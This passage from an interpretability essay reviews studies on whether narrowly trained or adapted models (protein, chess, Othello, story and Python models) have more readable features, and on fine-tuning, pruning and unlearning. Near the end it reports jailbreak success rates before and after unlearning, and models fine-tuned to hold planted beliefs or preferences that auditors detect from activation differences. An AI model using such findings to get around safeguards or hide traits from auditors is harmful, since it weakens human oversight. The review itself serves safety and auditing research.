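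Some of the differences had nothing to do with the data. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy, but widening it further to 2,048 added few. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors without reducing accuracy. Randomly rotating a layer's activations removed 80 per cent of the detectors, although the rotated layer contained the same information.

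A network's existing features also affect what it learns from new data. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, researchers took a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their original concept. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog detectors became horse and cow detectors. When a network trained on scenes was instead trained further on objects, 135 units kept their concept and the number of object detectors slowly fell. A narrow model made by adapting a general one may therefore keep many features from its earlier training, even if they aren't useful for its new data.

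## Models trained only on proteins, board games, stories or code

The CoinRun experiment varied how much of one game an agent saw. Researchers have also looked inside models trained only on proteins, board games, fiction or Python code, but almost always without comparing them to a broadly trained model of the same size. We can therefore learn more from these studies about what narrow models contain than about whether narrow training made them easier to read.

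### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of one such model, ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters. Each of its six layers represents every amino acid with 320 numbers, which Simon and Zou call neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on each layer.

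To find out what the neurons and features respond to, they used Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have labeled parts of proteins, such as binding sites. They tested 433 of these labels, or concepts, on 50,000 proteins. A neuron or feature counted as "on" wherever its value passed a threshold. Its precision for a concept was the share of amino acids where it was on that lay inside a region labeled with that concept. Its recall was the share of those regions where it was on at least once.

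This definition of recall is deliberately lenient. One feature activates at only two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall would be 0.011 if counted by amino acid, but is 1 when counted by region. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises from 0.02 to 1. A neuron or feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 both on the proteins used to pair it with the concept and on a separate test set. The table shows the highest counts for any layer.

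| | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Number that matched a concept | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share that matched a concept | 14% | 25% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

The autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so comparing 2,548 with 46 exaggerates the difference. The number of different concepts is a fairer comparison, because 320 neurons could have matched all 143. The matches also depend on what ESM-2 learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, none of the features matched a concept, although hundreds still matched a single type of amino acid. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2, perhaps from a revised analysis.)

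So by this test, this narrow model does not have clean neurons. Simon and Zou conclude that it stores most concepts in superposition, but the neuron counts alone can't establish that. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so even without superposition, only a few might match a concept.

The 2,548 features are better evidence because they outnumber the dimensions eight to one. But they match only 143 concepts, about 18 features per concept, and the autoencoder may have split some features into several. Some of the distinctions between them look real. Three features respond to the binding site of kinases, a family of enzymes, and each peaks at a different place within it. Of three features for barrel-shaped proteins, one identifies a single type with an F1 score of 0.998, while the other two respond to barrels more generally.

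Two more counts would help distinguish rotation from superposition. The first would rotate the 320 coordinates at random and check whether fewer than 46 still match. The second would test the neurons in the model's feedforward blocks, which do have a privileged basis.

MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes a separate study with the same difficulty, in which a model encodes a protein with only 480 neurons and each neuron responds to several features. An autoencoder spreads those features over about 20,000 units. Attention heads may be easier to label. According to *From conservation scores to language models*, one head in a protein model called TAPE directs 64 per cent of its attention to sites where cells chemically modify the protein, compared with a background rate of 0.8 per cent.

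None of these studies ran the same test on a model trained on ordinary text. ESM-2's small size is also a confound, because a layer with 320 dimensions may be crowded with features whatever the model is trained on. The results show that training only on proteins isn't enough to make a small model's coordinates readable, but those of a broad model of the same size might be even less readable.

### Othello and chess

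Unlike text, board games provide a list of properties that the network ought to represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two language models with the same architecture and a width of 512. One was trained on 20 million random games of Othello, which is played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The other was trained on 16 million chess games played by people. The training data for both contained only lists of moves.

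An Othello board has 128 basic properties, since each of the 64 squares can hold a disc of either color. A chessboard has 768, because each square can hold any of 12 kinds of piece, or 896 if we also count which squares are under threat and which the player can move to. The chess model has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, while the Othello model has far fewer properties than dimensions.

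Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each model and scored them on coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they found the feature that best detected each property and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they picked features that were right at least 95 per cent of the time about some property, then used them together to rebuild the board. They also trained linear probes, decoders that each learn to read one property from labeled boards.

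| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that both models are readable in one sense: an auditor who knows which property to look for can read it almost perfectly. Listing the properties without labels is much harder. Even the best autoencoders had no single good detector for many of them, although their features together could rebuild most of the board. (An appendix gives lower scores for chess, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.)

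The two autoencoder scores differ because many features respond to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3, whereas a person would describe the board one piece at a time. An auditor therefore can't work out from the rules of chess how many features to expect, since there are far more combinations of pieces than pieces.

The two models have the same architecture and width, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether the number of features matters. The test is only rough because one model learned from random moves and the other from human play. Chess has six times as many basic properties as Othello, but coverage was only slightly lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.52. The untrained Othello model also scored higher than the untrained chess model, so learning raised coverage more in chess. There is no sign here that the simpler board led to a much tidier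 list.

Sparsity may be part of the reason. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so no more than about 4 per cent of its 768 properties are true at once. On a full Othello board, half of the 128 properties are true. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) likewise reports that features were active far more often in an Othello model of width 128 than in language models. In the later feedforward layers, the average number active on one input came close to 128, though the paper says its autoencoders were probably not trained in the best way. An auditor of such a model would have to consider a large part of its short feature list at every move.

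Some of the chess model's scores don't reflect an understanding of the board. Even when the model's weights were random, a linear probe reached an F1 score of 0.85 at predicting whether the player still had a queen, because queens tend to disappear as games get longer. To avoid similarly misleading scores, the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares. When they included them, the reconstruction score for an autoencoder on the first layer, which contains little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

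The probes also did poorly on some ideas that chess players consider basic. Their F1 score was 1.00 for detecting check, but only 0.68 for a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) and 0.67 for a pin (where moving a piece would expose the king). The model may not represent these ideas, or may represent them in a way that a linear decoder can't read. Either way, a list of features drawn from a chess manual would not match what the model computes.

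Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to much newer designs such as Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned highly similar features of the board. This supports the idea that the data largely determine which features a network learns. The study does not show how those features are arranged among the neurons. Neither does the work of Karvonen and colleagues, who studied the residual stream and did not score individual neurons.

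### Children's stories and old novels

Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li's *TinyStories* (2023) makes the most direct claim that models trained on narrow data have more interpretable neurons. Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand, then trained small language models on them. They reported that these models' neurons were easier to interpret than those of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on web pages.

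GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, whereas models with fewer than 10 million can write fluent stories in this style. The two kinds of model differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred as well as in their data, so comparing them can't separate the effects of size and data. A small model could be harder to read because it has fewer neurons to share among its features. But it may also drop all but the most common features, which could make it easier to read, since the toy networks that dropped most features had the cleanest neurons.

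The evidence also consists of the text that most strongly activated a few neurons. The BERT experiment showed that such examples can look alike only because the test texts resemble each other, which is a particular risk with stories for small children.

If the difference is real, the stories' simple language may explain it better than narrow subject matter does. The stories cover many subjects, including animals, weather, quarrels and food, but in short sentences with few details. In the earlier calculation for a corpus of a hundred domains, halving the number of active features reduced the required width almost as much as deleting 99 of the domains.

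In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. The novels come from one literary period and often return to marriage, class and duty, so the corpus is narrow in subject matter, but its language is very rich. The model had eight layers with a width of 896, and the corpus had only about 7.6 million tokens.

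After training a sparse autoencoder on each layer, the researchers tested its features with 665 short prompts labeled with 11 concepts, such as family, wealth and scandal. The paper calls these features neurons, although they are units of the autoencoders. A feature counted as selective if it was strongly active on between 5 and 150 of the prompts and was active more often when one of the concepts was present than when it was absent. The first layer had 4 selective features and the seventh had 147, the most of any layer. Across all eight layers, 523 of almost 30,000 features were selective.

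Most of the 523 features were weak detectors. The researchers scored each by its average precision, which is 1 if the feature ranks every prompt with a concept above every prompt without it. The average score in each layer was between 0.22 and 0.27, although a few features scored above 0.55. A random ranking would score roughly the share of prompts that have the concept, which is around a tenth or more here. In the seventh layer, a typical feature scored 78 per cent as high on its second-best concept as on its best.

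Some of this mixing comes from the labels. The prompt "His wife" counts as an example of marriage, women and men, so any feature that responds to it will seem to combine all three. The small number of matches also reflects the choice of concepts. A feature for carriages or the weather would match none of the 11 concepts, even if it responded to nothing else.

The study can't show whether restricting the corpus to these novels helped, because it includes no model trained on broader text and no scores for the original neurons. Size is a problem here, as it was in *TinyStories*, but this model is too large for its training text rather than too small. If it has the usual proportions, its eight layers contain about 77 million weights, ten for every token of training text. It could therefore have memorized many passages, in which case some of its features may represent particular sentences.

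### Small circuits in models of Python code

Researchers can keep the training data narrow and change something else to see how much a model's readability depends on choices other than the data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models trained only on Python code. They compared ordinary networks, in which nearly every weight is in use, with networks whose training forced most weights to be zero.

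The researchers made the network sparse by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one feature over many neurons, because every extra neuron needs some of the few remaining weights.

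The researchers measured readability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other single channels) that could still do it with every other node frozen at its average value. They then counted the remaining connections.

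Circuits in the sparse network were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one when the two predicted code equally well overall. Both networks were trained only on Python, so the narrow data can't explain the difference. Training on a narrow domain therefore isn't enough to ensure that a network's circuits are as small as they could be.

In one sparse model, the entire circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, so the model can close the quotation with the matching mark. Removing the few nodes in such circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the network relies on them.

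Another circuit helped the researchers predict mistakes. To detect whether a list is nested inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers expected a very long list to dilute this average and make the model miss the nesting, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, so the circuit was not just a quirk of sparse training.

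In the sparse models' quotation circuit, some nodes had a single meaning across all the training data, but others did not. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the network, or that their models were still too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with millions in sparse autoencoders.

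Width made a difference. When the researchers set more weights to zero without changing a model's total size, its circuits shrank but it became worse at predicting code. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its circuits and its predictions improved. This fits the superposition theory, but the sparse and dense networks therefore differed in more than the number of connections. The sparse ones were also wider, and training let only one in four of their activations be nonzero.

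A sparse model is easier to read but needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to build leading models this way. They propose training a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception. Like dictionaries for a single domain, this would narrow the analysis without changing the general model.

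### The role of a single weight

In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) compared sparse and dense models on a second narrow dataset and included a model trained on broad text. They asked whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write small Python functions to describe those places. For example, one weight in the model trained on Python code mattered at the words "import" and "from".

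To test a description, the researchers restored the weight only at the places in the text that matched it. This had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent. Descriptions that covered more than half the text did not count. The strictest test required a description to hold up reliably on ten fresh samples of text.

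| Model | Training data | Nonzero weights that passed one fresh sample | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | Python | 35.3% | 15.0% ± 1.7 |
| Sparse story model | SimpleStories | 17.2% | 9.6% ± 1.1 |
| Dense story model | SimpleStories | 9.0% | 1.5% ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70M | The Pile, a broad text collection | 5.0% | 0.4% ± 0.3 |

The two story models learned from the same simple stories. They also had the same architecture, which makes comparing them cleaner than comparing the dense and sparse models of code. Sparse training raised the share of weights that passed the strictest test from 1.5 to 9.6 per cent.

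Of the pairs here, the dense story model and Pythia-70M come closest to a comparison of narrow and broad training. The story model scored 1.1 percentage points higher, but the gap has a standard error of about 0.7, so chance could explain it. The models also differ in size and design. If narrow training helped at all, it helped much less than sparse training did.

These figures concern weights, and a neuron with one clear label can have weights with several roles, so the label may not show exactly what the neuron computes. One neuron in the code model seemed simply to detect numbers, but according to their descriptions, some of its nine nonzero input weights were for one-digit numbers, some for two-digit numbers and others for three-digit numbers. One neuron in the sparse story model responded to verbs of speech, but its weights had five kinds of role, including suppressing verbs of thinking.

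The method probably favors code. Its functions can check for particular words and symbols but not for meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Programs contain many fixed symbols, which may be why Python scored higher than stories.

A readable circuit may also be misleading. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches what the whole network does. Drori trained the two story models and published them in a 2026 post titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

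### How many features a narrow domain has

Step 1 of the argument, that narrow data contain fewer features than broad data, is probably true of all these domains. But step 2 requires those features to fit into the network's layers, and a domain that sounds narrow may still have too many.

Proteins are the clearest example. In a revised version of *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou report that the ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters captures substantially more biological concepts than the smallest one, which has 8 million. Yang, Yang and Parsan, in *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction*, found a further increase with 3 billion parameters. These comparisons vary model size, so they can't show how narrow training affects readability, but they do suggest that the small model had left out many features of its one subject or stored them too weakly to find. A network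 with spare room could fill it with such rarer features, as in the example of the dog letters.

A dataset can also contain more than its label suggests. The sparse code model predicted Python best, with a loss of 2.34, followed by English stories at 3.70 and French Wikipedia at 4.50. It had probably learned some English from comments and variable names, so a list of the features in "Python code" would have to include some features of English.

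People have no names for some features of a narrow domain. Fewer than 20 per cent of the features that Simon and Zou found in ESM-2 matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but many of the others are still meaningful. When the researchers had a language model describe a sample of 1,200 features, the descriptions predicted how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins, with a typical correlation of 0.72. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot was almost unrelated to how well its description predicted its responses.

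In some cases, the database was incomplete. One feature, which responds to a single position in a pattern called the Nudix box, was strongly active on a protein that Swiss-Prot did not list as having the pattern. Another database confirmed that the pattern was there. Adams (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, reports other features that help to predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and suggests that they may reflect unknown mechanisms. Elhage and colleagues' worry about AlphaFold applies to such features, since an auditor might not be able to interpret even a neuron devoted to one of them.

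## Making a narrow model from scratch or from a general one

The protein, chess and story models learned from narrow data alone. But as Michaud and colleagues note, developers usually make a specialist model by training a general one further on a single task, which is called fine-tuning. They can also prune a general model, removing neurons that don't seem necessary for the task. Superposition theory concerns the data a network learned from, which for an adapted model includes broad data as well as narrow data.

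### Crowding after each route

In the hundred-domain example, a layer with 500 dimensions stored 100,000 features. Suppose the council now wants a model only for letters about dogs.

| Model | Features stored | Width | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 100,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Trained from scratch on dog letters | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned on dog letters, old features kept | 100,000 | 500 | 200 |
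| Pruned to half the width, only dog features kept | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |
| Pruned to half the width, all features kept | 100,000 | 250 | 400 |

Training a narrow model from scratch changes n and p from the start. Fine-tuning a general model uses the same narrow data, but the network already has directions for taxes and parking. Unless something removes them, the layer still holds as many features as before, even if it looks easier to read on letters about dogs.

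Pruning removes dimensions as well as features. Even if only the dog features remained, halving the layer's width would leave it with twice as many features per dimension as a full-width layer trained from scratch on dogs. Developers often prune a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run, but removing dimensions makes it harder to read.

### A skill that needed broad training

Training from scratch looks best in the table, but it works only if a network can learn the skill from narrow data. Michaud and colleagues designed an artificial task on which training from scratch on narrow data failed.

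Each input is a row of 68 bits. The first four are switches, and each switch has its own group of four bits among the other 64. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether that switch's group contains an odd number of ones. When all four are on, it must determine whether the 16 bits in the four groups contain an odd number of ones.

The researchers trained 40 networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, on an equal mix of the four easy tasks and the hard one. Twenty-seven learned the hard task, typically within 200 million examples. Of 40 networks trained on the hard task alone, none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

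A network that uses only 15 of the hard task's 16 relevant bits does no better than guessing, so training gets almost no signal from partial solutions. When training includes the easy tasks, the network can learn to check each group separately and then combine the four answers. A second hidden layer helps with this. Only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer succeeded, and widening that layer to match the deeper network's parameter count didn't help.

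The hard examples contain all the useful features, since every input includes all four groups and whether each group is odd matters as much as before. But they include no cases from which a network can learn about one group at a time. We therefore can't predict how many features a network will learn just by counting those in the data, even if the network has room for all of them.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. The training that helped also wasn't very broad, since each easy task was part of the hard one. A developer with this problem might need to add only the right elementary examples rather than the whole web, and the resulting model could still be fairly narrow.

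Real language can pose a similar problem. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained language models from random starting weights on collections of instructions for a single field, such as medicine. The models never learned to produce basic language and scored close to zero. But such collections are small, so the failure may be due more to the amount of text than to its narrowness. The models trained on simple children's stories did become fluent.

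### Removing a skill that shares neurons

If a skill requires broad training, a developer can train a general network and then try to keep only the part that performs that skill. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether this is the case, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of the bit tasks, each with three easy tasks and a hard one that combined them. They then tried to keep the networks' ability to do one hard task while removing their ability to do the other.

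They scored each neuron by how much the loss on the wanted task changed without it, and removed the neurons with the lowest scores first. Performance on the wanted task soon dropped, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. Often, a little training could also partly restore the unwanted task. That was too little training to learn either task from scratch, so part of the mechanism for the unwanted task must have survived. The result varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning permanently removed the ability to do the unwanted task.

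Scarcity of neurons need not be the cause. Michaud and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to keep the circuitry for a task in one place. They added such an incentive with a penalty called the group lasso:

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, so the penalty adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Two neurons with weight vectors of length 1 have a total penalty of 2. One neuron with a weight vector of length 1.41 has the same total squared weight but a penalty of only 1.41, so the penalty favors using fewer neurons.

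After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted task with this penalty, the researchers could prune more neurons, and they could no longer recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. This is good evidence that a developer can remove a skill from a small network, but not that the remaining neurons are easier to read. Moving a skill onto fewer neurons could even make each of them respond to more features, and the researchers did not measure this.

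### Even digits and Python code

Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with training from scratch and with distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. They started with a classifier of handwritten digits that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons, and wanted a small network that could classify the even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. For a network of a given size, pruning needed fewer training examples than the other two methods. Only pruning could consistently reach the target with fewer than 25 neurons.

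They found the same advantage with language models that predict Python code. Pruning the general model Llama-3.2-1B and then training it further on Python took much less data than training a new model of the same size, whether or not the new model was trained to imitate a larger one. The comparison doesn't count the data used to train the general model, so it applies to a developer who already has one.

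The choice of which parts to remove made little difference. In one test, the researchers cut half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions, choosing those that seemed least important for Python. After 5,365 steps of further training, the model's loss returned to its original value of about 1.3. A model pruned at random reached 1.301. The researchers saw no sign of a separate set of Python neurons that pruning could keep.

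The method of choosing parts may partly explain this result. Michaud and colleagues estimated each part's importance, because removing every part in turn to measure it would take too long. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual-stream dimensions, so choosing dimensions by score was close to choosing at random. The residual stream also has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its dimensions to divide into some for Python and others for everything else.

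Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the pruned language models only on Python. The models may have lost their knowledge of French and chemistry (4 features per dimension in the table above) or kept much of it in fewer dimensions (400 features per dimension).

### Suppressed abilities

Sasaki and colleagues did test what their narrowed models could still do. They had each model generate varied text and trained it to give every possible next token the same probability on that text. At the same time, they trained it on the medical instructions they wanted it to follow. They intended the model to forget everything else.

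With Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 37 to 36 per cent, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 13 per cent to less than 1. On easy science questions with four options, it fell from 59 to 41 per cent, still well above guessing. Prompts designed to get around the model's safety training had worked about half the time, and now almost never did. (The researchers replaced nearly uniform outputs with a fixed refusal.)

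Some harmful abilities returned when the researchers fine-tuned one of the narrowed models on just 400 general instructions, after which about 40 per cent of attacks succeeded. They conclude that the narrowing had suppressed these abilities without fully erasing them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) likewise describes networks whose recall of invented biographies fell sharply after fine-tuning, although the knowledge remained. An auditor therefore can't infer from a low test score that the underlying features are gone.

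### Old features during fine-tuning

A simple calculation suggests why old features might survive. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, study a toy layer that stores features along directions Wᵢ, as in the autoencoder. The next layer reads the activations through a vector r to produce one output:

y′ = r · Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ

If the correct answer is y and the loss is ½(y′ − y)², one training step with learning rate η changes the direction of feature i by

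ΔWᵢ = −η(y′ − y)xᵢr.

When feature i is absent, xᵢ is zero and training doesn't change the feature's direction. If the council fine-tuned such a layer only on letters about dogs, the directions of the tax features would not change.

Weight decay could gradually erase them, because it shrinks unused directions too. But with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps would shrink them by only about 2 per cent. Features present in the new data but useless for the new task are at greater risk. In experiments by Masip and colleagues, such features faded and overlapped more with others. If the council fine-tuned its model only to identify breeds, it might damage the feature for French more than the features for taxes.

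Fine-tuning a real network doesn't adjust each direction separately, since a change to an early layer can alter many features in later ones. Masip and colleagues found some forgetting in deeper toy networks even when the tasks shared no features. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that high learning rates made another simple network forget many of the features it had learned earlier but didn't need for its new task. So fine-tuning can reduce the number of features, but the result depends on the training settings as well as the data.

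Measurements on language models mostly suggest that the old features remain after fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model separately on four tasks, with at most 2,000 examples each. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But when Chopra passed them through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity of the feature values was as low as 0.56 in a late layer.

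The two figures are compatible. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28 per cent of that length, which could be enough to switch some features on or off. Chopra found that some of the affected features were unrelated to the task. But a few strong features can dominate the similarity score, so a score of 0.56 doesn't mean that nearly half of the features changed. The autoencoder also had no directions for anything the model had newly learned, so the result isn't a count of features lost or gained.

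Other studies found more concentrated changes. According to *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of an autoencoder's features. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues examined ten models fine-tuned to have a narrow behavior, such as believing a false fact. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared dictionary for two models, and modified it to look for differences between them. The effects of fine-tuning were usually concentrated in one or two directions.

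Even those directions may not be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that a crosscoder can list a concept as unique to the fine-tuned model when the original model represents it with a combination of other directions. The third row of the table, where the old features remain, therefore seems the best guess for ordinary narrow fine-tuning. Nobody has complete lists of the features before and after fine-tuning, so this guess is unconfirmed.

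### Traces of the training subject

Fine-tuning may change a model only a little, but the change can be easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. They ran each pair on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words, and also added them to the model's activations as it generated text.

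The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the results often showed what the fine-tuning was about. A model trained on false baking advice produced words such as "Culinary". Another model had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences, and its difference translated to "cat".

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent that could also ask the models five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could ask fifty questions but had no access to the activations did so for only 39 per cent. The first agent did worse on details, earning one of the top two grades for 30 per cent of the models.

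The researchers suspect overfitting. Every fine-tuning document was about the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they undid the change along this direction, three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three became better at predicting web text. A model fine-tuned on dog letters might keep its "this letter is about dogs" feature active even when it reads a letter about taxes.

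Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, although one of the three models also learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no trace. Here, narrow training data made the difference between two models easier to read, rather than a single model.

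Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels what they share. If the council fine-tuned its general model on dog letters, an auditor might see "dogs" in the difference almost at once, but would learn nothing about the tax and parking features that both models share. To rule out unwanted behavior, the auditor would still have to examine up to 100,000 features in 500 dimensions. The method also requires an earlier version of the model, so an auditor with only the finished model couldn't use it. In tests on two models, a version from before chat training worked about as well as the immediate predecessor.
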